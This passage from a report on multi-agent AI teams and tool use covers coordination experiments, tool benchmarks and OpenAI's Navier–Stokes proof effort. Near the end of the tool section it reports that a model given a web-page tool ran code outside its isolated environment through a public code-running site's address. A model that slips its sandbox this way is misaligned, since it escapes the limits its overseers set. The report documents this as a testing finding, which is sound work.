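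In Park and colleagues' second task, agents wrote a program to pack between 100 and 10,000 small pieces, made of squares like Tetris pieces, into the smallest possible rectangle. A scorer ran the program on 70 hidden cases. The score was the average share of the rectangle that the pieces filled. The agents could submit as often as they liked.

In the best three-hour run, a team of three Sonnet agents went through these steps:

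1. Agent 1 laid the pieces in rows and then along the upper edge of the pieces already in place. Agent 2 put each piece in the lowest free spot. Both approaches stalled near 0.80 because they left enclosed gaps that later pieces couldn't fill.
2. Agent 1 noticed the gaps and proposed putting each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares. Its own program was slow, and for about half an hour the score barely moved.
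3. Agent 2 rebuilt the method from agent 1's message, without reading the code, and made it faster. The score rose to nearly 0.87.
4. Agent 2 then compared every orientation of each piece, and the score passed 0.90.
5. Agent 3 changed the rule so that touching the walls of the rectangle counted too. Further refinements brought the score to 0.945.

The previous record was 0.894. The best of 60 solo runs, which together used as many agent-hours as the 20 team runs, reached 0.883. The team's result left 5.5 percent of the area empty, less than half the 11.7 percent left by the best solo program.

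Agent 1's message was necessary for this result but far from enough. The strongest solo agent also tried the contact rule, and other teams considered comparing every orientation. Those teams ran into the limit of two seconds per case, while agent 2 wrote a program fast enough to meet it. The researchers report only the highest-scoring run of each kind, so the result shows how well a team can perform but not what is typical.

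Longer runs did not close the gap. With up to 72 hours, the better of two four-agent teams running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.922, and the best of 12 solo runs scored 0.893. For Sonnet, the figures were 0.910 and 0.891.

The third task was to write the smallest possible program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4 percent accuracy. A team of four agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked on it for 96 hours. Their program was 1,957 bytes, while the smallest program from four solo runs was 3,160 bytes. The smallest human design that Park and colleagues knew of was 2,461 bytes after they compressed it. The team trailed the solo agents for about the first hour.

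Toward the end, one agent had shrunk its model to 1,993 bytes, but the team's best was already 1,970. The agent combined its model with a teammate's way of scoring the digits and reached 1,959 bytes. The teammate then saved the last two bytes by reordering some of the numbers. An agent working alone would have had only its own half of this combination. Still, this was a single team run, and another team might have done much worse.

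### Studies in which teams gained little or lost

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested many more tasks and ways of organizing a team. The latest version covers 260 combinations of model, task and organization, with nine models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some teams had a manager, some debated as equals and some combined the two. In a fourth type, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without picking the best, so it is not a best@k baseline. The researchers gave single agents and teams equal budgets, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial.

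Averaged over all tasks and types of team, the teams scored 0.3 percent lower than single agents, but the results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with a manager scored 63.1 percent, compared with 34.9 percent for a single agent. One agent could read regulatory news while a second searched company filings and a third assessed the effects on the business. On a planning test based on Minecraft, the same type of team scored 28.2 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for a single agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. The team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the crafting needed doing. The team then used up its small budget on messages about these steps.

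Kim and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that adding agents tends to lower the score once a single agent solves more than about 45 percent of the tasks. The evidence for this ceiling is limited. In their statistical model, it comes from an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents. That interaction is only suggestive after correction for multiple tests, and it loses significance when the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks. The single agent's score by itself remains significant under both checks, but it mostly reflects that teams also do better on easier tasks.

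The way of measuring gains can also produce an apparent ceiling. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing odds, because percentage scores leave less room for improvement near the top. For example, multiplying the odds of success by 1.7 raises a score of 20 percent to 30, which looks like a gain of one half, but raises a score of 80 percent only to 87, which looks like a gain of about one eleventh.

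Later tests also found that teams often bring no benefit, though not always for the reason Kim and colleagues give. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) examined customer service, where a single agent did better than a team at every level of model capability tested with a fixed simulated user. The ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because weaker models should then have gained from teamwork. The study points instead to the task, in which customers reveal what they want one message at a time, so a team can't divide the work in advance. The team was also handicapped because its planner couldn't see the descriptions of the tools that another agent had to use. That agent carried out as written only 25 percent of the planner's orders to change data.

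*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) used an automated search to improve both a single agent and a team of agents on simulated household tasks. The single agent's success rate rose from 65.7 to 75.4 percent, and the team's reached 76.9 percent, a difference of two tasks out of 134. When the team could use two to three times as much computing during the search, the two scored the same. Almost all of the improved team's advantage over the original single agent came from the search, so comparing only those two would overstate the benefit of teamwork.

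### Does performance peak at a certain team size?

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, concluded that performance rises up to a best team size and then falls. They tested old models from 2024, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, with 7 to 72 billion weights. One to eight agents took turns discussing a multiple-choice question for three rounds, each reading the entire conversation so far, and then the first agent wrote the answer. The small models only got worse as the team grew. The best team size for the large models differed by subject, and accuracy in logical reasoning fell sharply in bigger groups.

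More agents also mean a longer conversation to read, which could explain the decline. To rule this out, Li and colleagues padded every conversation to the same length with neutral text. In abstract algebra, the large Qwen model then scored 60.8 percent with two agents, 72.6 with four and 64.7 with eight. But each subject had only 17 questions, which the agents answered three times, so these scores represent 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers also looked for an inverted U only in cases where at least two team sizes had matched or beaten the single agent. In such cases, random variation alone will often produce a peak in the middle.

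Stronger evidence for a best team size comes from longer tasks with newer models. In their experiments with a fixed number of agents, Wang and colleagues ran a 2026 Qwen model on 12 tasks, with up to 12 hours per agent. The advantage of a team over the same number of separate agents grew with team size up to about ten agents. Beyond the best size, adding agents as new teams helped more than adding them to existing teams. The best size varied by task. On one task, both teams of 50 reached the maximum score of 100, while twenty teams of five did no better than separate agents.

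The decline in large groups may depend on how much their members have to read. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which agents publish findings to a shared datastore, without assigned jobs or any obligation to finish anything. Its performance kept improving up to 128 agents, while other systems leveled off or declined. The study attributes their decline to letting agents read without limit. In Li and colleagues' design, every agent reads everything, so the total amount of text read grows with the square of the team size. A peak at four or five agents may therefore be due more to that design than to a general limit on team size.

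### Training a model to work in teams

Developers had trained most of these models to work alone, and the researchers then prompted them to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would move beyond such prompts. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 120 billion weights to work as a team. A chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. All the agents run on the same weights. During training, every agent received the same reward, based on what the team achieved before a deadline, so working in parallel increased the reward whenever it helped the team get more done.

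The teams worked differently as training progressed. At first, most opening plans for software projects assigned each agent a part of the program to write. By the end, plans more often had one lead engineer write most of the program while others tested and reviewed it. The share of teams in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. Training also changed how often the agents reported problems to humans, which matters for oversight.

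The table shows the trained model's scores, in percent, on five of the 18 benchmarks. The last two columns are baselines without communication. One is a single agent that had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the eight-hire team, and the other is eight separate agents, with the same model choosing among their answers.

| Benchmark | One agent | 2 hires | 4 hires | 8 hires | One agent, equal tokens | Eight separate agents |
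|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional tasks | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Web search | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| Software repair | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |

On proofs, the eight-hire team scored 39.0 percent and a single agent scored 23.8 percent, but a single agent using as many tokens as the team scored 38.8 percent. On the 11 benchmarks where the team beat the ordinary single agent, letting a single agent think longer recovered about four fifths of the combined gain. Across 14 benchmarks, eight agents working separately came within a point of the team on average. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra computing and needed no communication.

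The teams' clearest advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues calculated that, excluding delays from busy servers, the eight-hire team took 48 minutes per proof problem and the single agent with equal tokens took 132. On average, the single agent took three times as long as the team, and the eight separate agents took nearly twice as long. This speed is a gain in capability for a user with a deadline, even though nearly the same results are possible without a team given more time.

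The team with four hires scored 45.2 percent on proofs, beating the eight-hire team and both baselines. The comparison with the baselines somewhat favors the team, because it uses the best of three team sizes, picked after the results were known. On professional tasks, the score rose with every increase in team size, and the eight-hire team beat both baselines by at least four points.

The researchers also tested two models without this training in the same harness. Nemotron 3 Super, which shares Avalon-M1's base model, and a larger model called Inkling Small each scored lower with eight hires than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Their average losses were 2.7 and 5.2 points, while the trained model gained 3.6. Zarov and colleagues note that the untrained models may have struggled because the tools were unfamiliar. The trained model's gain could also be partly due to weak solo performance, because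 only a fifth of its training attempts were solo. But it outscored Nemotron on 17 of the 18 benchmarks when both worked alone, so neglect of solo skills is unlikely to explain much of the gain.

### When communication helps

Four differences between the experiments could explain why some teams gained and others lost: how large a budget each agent had, whether there was a verifier, how easily the task could be divided, and whether the agents were trained to work as a team.

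**Budget per agent.** The evidence is most direct here, because Park and colleagues cut the budget while keeping the games, the model and the team the same, and the teams went from winning to losing. Coordination also held teams back early on in other experiments. On research and engineering problems lasting up to 12 hours, Avalon-M1's single agent led for roughly the first 24 minutes, and then the teams with two and four hires moved slightly ahead. When Park and colleagues' teams took the lead, each agent had written about 80 times Kim and colleagues' budget of 4,800 tokens, so many of Kim and colleagues' teams may have run out of budget before coordination could help. The budget needed depends on the task, though, since Kim and colleagues' teams gained a great deal on financial analysis with the same 4,800 tokens.

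**A verifier.** Park and colleagues explain their teams' success by what they call verified progress sharing. Suppose a problem has two steps. Agent A would need one hour for the first and nine for the second, and agent B would need eight and two. Working separately, both take ten hours. If A shares its solution to the first step and B then solves the second, they finish in three. For a problem with m steps, where X is the time that agent i needs for step j,

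time for separate agents = the smallest, over agents i, of (X_i1 + X_i2 + … + X_im)

time for a team = (smallest X_i1) + (smallest X_i2) + … + (smallest X_im)

The team can use a different agent's success at each step, whereas one of the separate agents has to complete the whole sequence. Suppose there are ten steps and a four-hour limit, and each step takes an agent one hour on average, with a constant chance of success at any moment.

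| Agents | Separate agents succeed | Team succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 28% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 76% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 96% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 99.5% |

In this model, success rises very steeply but without a break, and adding the third agent produces the largest increase. The advantage depends on whether agents can tell which partial solution is worth continuing. If they can check only the finished result, the problem has just one step for the purposes of sharing, and the two formulas give the same time. The team also loses its advantage if its members all pursue the same idea. Five agents that search no better than two succeed only 28 percent of the time.

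This fits LP85 well. A game shows when a player has cleared a level, so a teammate can trust the moves that worked. The best of five separate agents started at 72 percent on the first levels and fell to zero by the fourth level, as expected if each agent has to clear every level alone.

The idea that teams benefit from feedback while they work also fits a case where teamwork didn't help. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the official grader runs only after the agents have finished. Teams of two succeeded on 60.7 percent of the tasks, while at least one of two separate agents succeeded on 62.4 percent. On other versions of the benchmark, Avalon-M1's eight-hire team and Kim and colleagues' teams with a manager both did worse than a single agent. But these tasks differ from the games in many ways besides feedback. A more decisive test would hide the score from teams working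 on the packing problem and see whether their advantage disappears.

Dividing the work clearly helped on financial analysis and on Avalon-M1's professional tasks, and having nothing to divide hurt in planning and customer service. Amdahl's law predicts the same pattern for speed. Teams cannot divide an ARC-AGI-3 game in advance, because each level builds on what players learned in the previous one, but they still gained by searching for the same next step in parallel. Teams can therefore gain by dividing a task, and they also seem to gain when a verifier confirms each step.

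A team can also get better results by searching more broadly, without becoming more efficient. According to Park and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that coordinated found more security vulnerabilities than independent ones, but they also used more tokens and searched more material. Where both groups had searched the same material, they used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability.

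**Training for teamwork.** Avalon-M1 gained from a harness that lowered most scores for two other models, so training probably matters when the harness is complicated. It isn't always necessary, since Park and colleagues used ordinary commercial models whose agents needed to do little more than read a log, test an idea and write down the result. Avalon-M1's agents also had to plan an organization, hire specialists and choose which channels to follow. A model that isn't trained for teamwork may therefore show no gain in one harness and a large gain in a simpler one.

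## Experiments on connecting models to tools

A tool can give a model an ability that none of its copies has. A team of instances without tools can still do only what language models can do, so if no member knows today's share prices, the team can't find them out by exchanging messages.

### How a model calls a tool

Language models only produce text, so the harness has to operate the tools. For example, if a user asks whether the 8:15 train from Leeds is late, a harness connected to the railway's live timetable has to do the lookup.

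1. The harness adds a list of tools to the model's context. The entry for the timetable gives a name, a sentence about what the tool does, and the inputs it needs (a station and a time).
2. The model writes a request in a fixed format, with the tool's name and the inputs "Leeds" and "8:15".
3. The harness recognizes the format, pauses the model and sends the request to the railway's software.
4. The harness copies the reply, "12 minutes late", into the context, and the model continues. It can now answer the user or call another tool.

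The model picks tools by reading their descriptions, so a tool that works perfectly may go unused if its description is vague.

Without a common standard, developers have to write separate code for each pairing of a model with a tool, so connecting ten models to 200 tools takes 2,000 pieces of code. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, sets a common format for tool descriptions, requests and results. Each tool and each model's harness then needs only one adapter, which reduces the total to 210. Adding another tool takes one more adapter instead of ten pieces of code. The standard doesn't make any tool more powerful, but it can let all ten models gain the use of a new tool on the day it comes out, instead of one by one over months.

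### Why a tool can produce a step

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, lists the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026. Without a search engine, even a large number of instances could correctly report a court ruling from August only by guessing.

Exact calculation is less clear-cut, because a model can work through arithmetic in writing. But a model that gets 99.9 percent of steps right would make at least one mistake in more than 99 percent of 5,000-step calculations, while a short program can do each one reliably in a fraction of a second.

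Tools also let a model act. In drug-design work that Anthropic described at the launch of Claude Mythos 5, the model chose where on a protein a drug should bind, selected and ran the design programs, and recovered when a run failed. It matched or beat skilled operators without human assistance, and it found strong candidates for nine of 14 target proteins. Without the programs, the model could only have planned this work.

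Tools are the clearest case of a step change because there is often no partial connection. Merged weights can be mixed in any proportion and a memory store can grow entry by entry, but a model either can or can't reach a live timetable. The change is usually narrow and easy to foresee, since anyone who connects a timetable knows roughly which questions the model will then be able to answer. Surprises are more likely with general tools, such as the ability to run any program, because their effect depends on how the model uses them.

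### Scores with and without tools

Anthropic tested three of its models on the same benchmarks with and without tools. The table gives both scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography (reading specialized charts) | 29.6 → 83.0 | 36.6 → 84.2 | 42.6 → 86.2 |
| BenchCAD (reconstructing machine parts) | 36.6 → 82.1 | 37.6 → 67.5 | 43.7 → 84.3 |
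| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 56.6 → 63.6 | 57.8 → 63.8 | 60.9 → 65.0 |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 83.4 → 85.5 | 82.7 → 87.1 | 85.4 → 85.1 |

On Chartography, the tools let models crop images and run code on a small isolated computer. They doubled Fable 5.1's score, nearly tripled Opus 5's, and narrowed the gap between the models from 13 points to about three. Opus 5 with tools scored almost twice as high as Fable 5.1 without them. Anthropic found that analyzing and cropping images with code could be much more cost-effective than reasoning alone.

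BenchCAD shows the model pictures of a machine part from several angles and asks for a program that draws it. The score is the volume that the drawn part and the real one share, divided by the total volume the two cover together. With tools, the model can draw its attempt, compare it with the pictures and correct it, so the tools serve as a rough verifier. Fable 5 and Opus 5 were only a point apart without tools but almost 15 points apart with them, so testing them only without tools would have missed most of the difference.

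On Chartography, tools added about as many points as nearly two years of ordinary progress would at the pace from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 came out about three months after Fable 5 and scored six points higher without tools, while tools added 43.6 points. The same calculation for Humanity's Last Exam gives about four months. Both estimates are only rough because they extrapolate from just two models.

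Tools help little when the model already has what it needs. On GDP.pdf, which supplies the documents, Fable 5.1 did no better with tools than without. On 49 recent research problems in mathematics, tools raised the score of Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, from 91.3 to 93.9 percent. That difference is five correct answers in 196 attempts and could easily be due to chance.

A table in R&D World (2026) adds four earlier pairs of scores on Humanity's Last Exam. With tools, GPT-5.5's score rose from 41.4 to 52.2 percent, Opus 4.8's from 49.8 to 57.9, Mythos Preview's from 56.8 to 64.7 and Mythos 5's from 59.0 to 64.5. Models that scored higher without tools gained less. The ceiling at 100 percent doesn't explain this, because the gains also shrink when measured as odds. Tools multiplied GPT-5.5's odds of a right answer by about 1.5 and Fable 5.1's by only 1.2. OpenAI and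 Anthropic ran their own tests with their own tools, so their results are only loosely comparable.

A tool that greatly improves one model's performance may add little to its successor's. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the model had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen, while earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. Fable 5.1's gains from tools may already be out of date, since Anthropic presented its successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

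### Tools measured in training compute

Percentage points on different benchmarks aren't comparable. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. Take a model trained with an amount of computing C, add the tool and measure the new performance. Then estimate C′, the amount of training computing that would give the same performance without the tool. The ratio is

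compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, could use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and two other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and used about 20 times as much training compute. The tools therefore improved Toolformer's performance on these questions more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Teaching it to use them took about 0.1 percent as much compute as its original training. A web browser improved another model's performance on a question-answering test as much as a more than 13-fold increase in training compute would have.

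These figures don't mean that a calculator makes a model as good as one trained with 20 times the compute, because a calculator helps only with arithmetic, while more training tends to help with nearly everything. The measured gain also depends on how well the baseline model was trained. Lifland, Becker and Campos point out in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* that asking models to think step by step first appeared to be worth more than nine times the training compute, but only about 1.5 times in a later study of more adequately trained models. The comparison with GPT-3 could have the same weakness. Compute-equivalent gain also fails as a measure where a tool's benefit is clearest. No amount of training in June could have taught a model about a ruling in August, so a search engine's compute-equivalent gain on a question about that ruling is infinite.

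Newer estimates mostly measure gains beyond those from basic tool access. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a tenfold gain on certain benchmarks for models that reason at length before they answer. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied whole harnesses, using public results for 18 models on tests of coding, science and web use. In the strongest cases, switching to a harness built for the test let a model reach the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They equate this with two years of progress, because the price of a given performance typically falls tenfold each year. The harness they used for comparison already had tools, so this gain comes on top of basic access to them. On GAIA, the set of research tasks that several of the memory experiments used, the same switch improved some models and made others worse.

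By contrast, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that these two commercial harnesses were probably no better than METR's own, even though Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into them. METR, which tests AI systems, measured how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model usually fails at it. Perhaps most of the gain comes from reaching a reasonably good harness, and further refinements add much less.

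Clark, in *Import AI 438*, argues that there is still an overhang in hacking. The evidence is a trial on a real university network with about 8,000 machines, in which a purpose-built harness called ARTEMIS performed at the level of security professionals. Three other harnesses found no vulnerabilities, but in two of them the agent refused the task, so part of the gap reflects unwillingness rather than inability.

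### When more tools make a model worse

Every additional tool takes up space in the context and gives the model another option it could choose by mistake. In a simulation with 120 tools, listed in Wizwand's *Tool Use on Simulated 120-tool benchmark 500 tasks 1.0*, including every tool's description took about 47,000 tokens per turn, while a method that selected the relevant tools needed about 2,400.

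*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of wrong choices. A skill here is a short description plus instructions for a task, and it may also call an outside tool. Li first replaced small teams of agents with one agent that had each member's role as a skill. With three or four skills, the single agent's accuracy stayed within a few points of the team's, and it used about half as many tokens.

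Li then built artificial libraries of five to 200 skills and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024, to choose the right skill for each request. Both chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20 percent of the time with 200. Li fitted the decline with

accuracy = α ÷ (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o, κ was 83.5 and γ was 1.56. The fitted accuracy is about 67 percent with 50 skills, 42 percent with 100 and 20 percent with 200.

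Accuracy declines more gradually than Li's term "phase transition" suggests. The skill library has to grow about 17-fold for GPT-4o and 13-fold for GPT-4o-mini for accuracy to fall from 90 to 10 percent of its starting level. An operator would see a sudden drop in accuracy only if they went from 20 skills to 200 in one step.

Similarity between skills caused much of the loss in accuracy. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When Li replaced half of the 20 with lookalikes of the other half, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. In one such pair, one skill adds up numbers and the other averages them. With ten skills and two lookalikes for each, GPT-4o was right 70 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 37 percent of the time, little better than the 33 percent expected from finding the right group of three and guessing within it. Longer instructions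 made no clear difference to accuracy.

Li found that models chose more accurately when they first picked a group of similar skills and then a skill within that group. In libraries of 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45 to 84 percent and GPT-4o's from about 63 to 72 percent. Some of the errors would have been harmless in practice, because the libraries included near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", of which only one counted as correct. None of the skills called an outside tool, and Li measured only the choice of skill, not whether the agent completed the task. Newer models may well handle larger libraries, but models choose tools from descriptions just as they choose skills, so a common standard that makes tools easy to add also makes selection errors more likely.

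### Gains from one tool and gains from a combination

Most experiments compare a model that has no tools with one that has several, so they can't show whether one tool makes another more useful. Testing this for two tools requires four conditions: neither tool, the first alone, the second alone, and both.

Suppose a model has to find last month's sales figures on a website and calculate a trend. It can find the figures only with a search tool, and then it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Once it has the figures, it calculates the trend correctly 30 percent of the time by itself and 95 percent of the time if it can run code. The model therefore completes the task 27 percent of the time with search alone, never with code alone, and 86 percent of the time with both. The gain from adding both tools is much larger than the sum of the gains from adding each alone. A developer who added code first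 would have judged it worthless for this task, then seen success rise from zero to 86 percent after adding search.

Almost no published evidence isolates the effect of connecting models to tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic's models received web search, a tool for opening pages, and code execution all at once. Gundlach and colleagues write that their data are too coarse to separate tools from the other parts of a harness. Davidson and colleagues left open how much several additions could improve performance when combined.

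Lifland and colleagues offered guesses, labeled as such, for the compute-equivalent gain from each tool on an average task: eight for a web browser, two for retrieving similar texts and seven for Toolformer's set of tools. If the gains multiplied fully, the total would be 112. They assumed a great deal of overlap, since all three help a model look things up, and arrived at 16. They discuss only one measured combination, of two ways to organize an agent's reasoning and actions, and its gains came close to multiplying fully on one benchmark. Their estimate for tools could therefore be much too low, or about right if tools overlap more than those two methods did.

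*EsoLang-Bench* (2026), which uses deliberately strange programming languages, offers a rare test of adding a second component. In one of the languages, GPT-5.4 solved 11.2 percent of the problems when it could run its programs, read the errors and try again, about ten times its score without this feedback. Another setup added a critic, a model that commented on each failure in words but only interpreted errors the programming model could already read. Adding the critic doubled the computing per round and brought no significant improvement across the languages.

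With 20 tools there are 190 possible pairs and more than a million possible sets, so testers can't try them all. Anthropic found one unexpected combination while preparing its tests on Humanity's Last Exam. It had given a model a tool for opening web pages at any address. The model could write a small program into the address of a public website that runs such programs, which let it execute code outside the isolated environment and make any web request. Anthropic then restricted the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation.

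## What large groups of connected agents have done in practice

The largest team in the controlled experiments had 128 agents. AI companies have connected thousands, often in several ways at once, to work on unsolved problems. The results are more impressive than any from the controlled experiments. But the companies wanted a proof or a program, so they rarely tried the same task with unconnected agents for comparison.

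### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether the speed of a flow that starts smooth can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as its center shrinks. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal argument, verified the proof.

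OpenAI began the project on September 1, after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, math problems with a $1 million prize each. Four days earlier, it had started training a new model, which was already significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Staff assigned groups of agents to all the open prize problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that smooth flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down.

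Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. In about 50 hours, they proved that such a fluid can break down even without an outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Staff also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model as soon as it was available.

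Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group. They then prompted the groups with those insights. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance and ran about 10,000 agents at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

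The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. The agents sent an average of one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they worked for long stretches between messages. If there were 10,000 agents, each wrote an average of 13 million tokens and sent about three messages an hour. In Park and colleagues' games, teams overtook separate agents once each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. At that average, the Navier–Stokes agents wrote over 30 times as much, so they probably had enough tokens for coordination to help.

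Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer and blogger Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

### How much the connections contributed

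OpenAI didn't report a run by a single agent, or by many agents that couldn't message each other. A single agent with the same budget would be impractical, because at the pace of an average agent in the group it would take about 100 years to write 130 billion tokens. A better baseline is 10,000 isolated agents with the same model, the same Euler proof and the same number of tokens, which would cost several million dollars more. Without that baseline, the proof can't pass the reach test. One result from one group size also can't show how the gain changes with group size.

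The other groups in the project can't serve as a baseline because they had different assignments. Some were trying to prove that smooth flows always stay smooth, which may be false. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a proof that a flow can break down without any outside force. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), nobody had yet checked the proof independently, and the pair had not released its numerical part. If the proof is correct, no group of any size could have proved that smooth flows always stay smooth.

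The new model probably explains a large part of the success. In August, an early version of Astra had already solved ten problems whose main results had not advanced in at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, less than a thousandth of the Navier–Stokes bill. That figure leaves out failures. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI acknowledged trying other major problems without success but did not disclose how many.

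OpenAI's later work also suggests that many research problems don't require 10,000 agents. In October, the company released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had produced from about 4,000 attempted problems, as Liu recounts. If every attempt had used as many tokens as Navier–Stokes, the whole set would have cost about $26 billion at public prices, so the typical attempt must have used far fewer. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, and OpenAI soon withdrew three because of a sign error, but even a few dozen correct ones would be enough to show that many problems can be solved with fewer agents.

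Human decisions mattered too. Staff chose the easier problems, recognized that the Euler proof made Navier–Stokes the most promising target, and moved agents there. Giving the Euler proof to the Navier–Stokes agents was a simple connection between the two groups, but isolated agents could also have received the proof in a longer prompt.

Isolated agents can also follow instructions to try different approaches, and those instructions may have helped a lot. Even if the correlation between their results is only 0.01, 10,000 copies of one model are equivalent to about 99 independent agents, so anything that lowers the correlation raises that number substantially.

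That leaves the messages inside the groups and the insights that Codex carried between them, both of which plausibly helped. A long proof has many intermediate steps, and pooling is most valuable when different agents can find different steps. However, the agents couldn't check their progress as reliably as players of a game that announces each cleared level. OpenAI describes the Lean check as a separate stage after the agents had found the proof, so the agents probably had to judge most partial results by reasoning or running calculations. A convincing but wrong lemma could have spread through a group as easily as a correct one.

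Understanding the finished proof doesn't take thousands of agents. OpenAI's report on it is 166 pages long, and in November *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) gave a self-contained version that simplifies the construction while using two of OpenAI's ideas. If so many agents were needed at all, they were needed to search for the proof. Isolated agents can also search in parallel, which makes the missing baseline more important.

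### The work of Buckmaster and Alpöge

The closest thing to an outside comparison is Buckmaster and Alpöge's personal collaboration. They had been working on related equations for about a year, with help from Claude and Codex. Quanta Magazine reports that they and OpenAI's agents both relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without AI. The strategy builds a solution from an infinite sequence of well-behaved layers. Their sum breaks down as intended, but it requires an external force that isn't smooth, so the remaining task was to make that force smooth.

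Progress was slow for most of the year. In mid-August 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge showed that solutions of the Euler equations and the related Boussinesq equations can break down under a smooth force. By August 22, they had verified the Euler proof in Lean. They also had an unfinished result for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened friction. They posted their work the night before OpenAI's announcement.

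The models' share of this work varied. In the paper on flow through porous media, *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), humans came up with the ideas for adapting the earlier construction. Claude identified the key elements of the existing proof and reproduced it, and Claude and Codex wrote most of the text and kept track of the constants. A language model generated the first version of the Euler proof, which Buckmaster called the most horrendous proof he had ever read.

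Buckmaster and Alpöge, two experts directing AI tools, came within a step or two of the forced Navier–Stokes result by a similar route. This suggests that the problem had become much easier by the time OpenAI's agents started on it, and that a group of 10,000 agents wasn't the only way to make progress. But OpenAI's agents finished their proof less than four days after the project began, and on the way they solved the Euler problem without an outside force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not done.

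The comparison cannot isolate the effect of connecting agents because the two efforts differed in too many other ways. OpenAI had a stronger model and far more compute, while Buckmaster and Alpöge contributed years of expertise and themselves carried insights between AI sessions. The efforts were also not fully independent, since the rumor that prompted OpenAI's project turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster. Merely hearing that a problem has been solved can help a company, because it then knows where using compute is likely to produce results.

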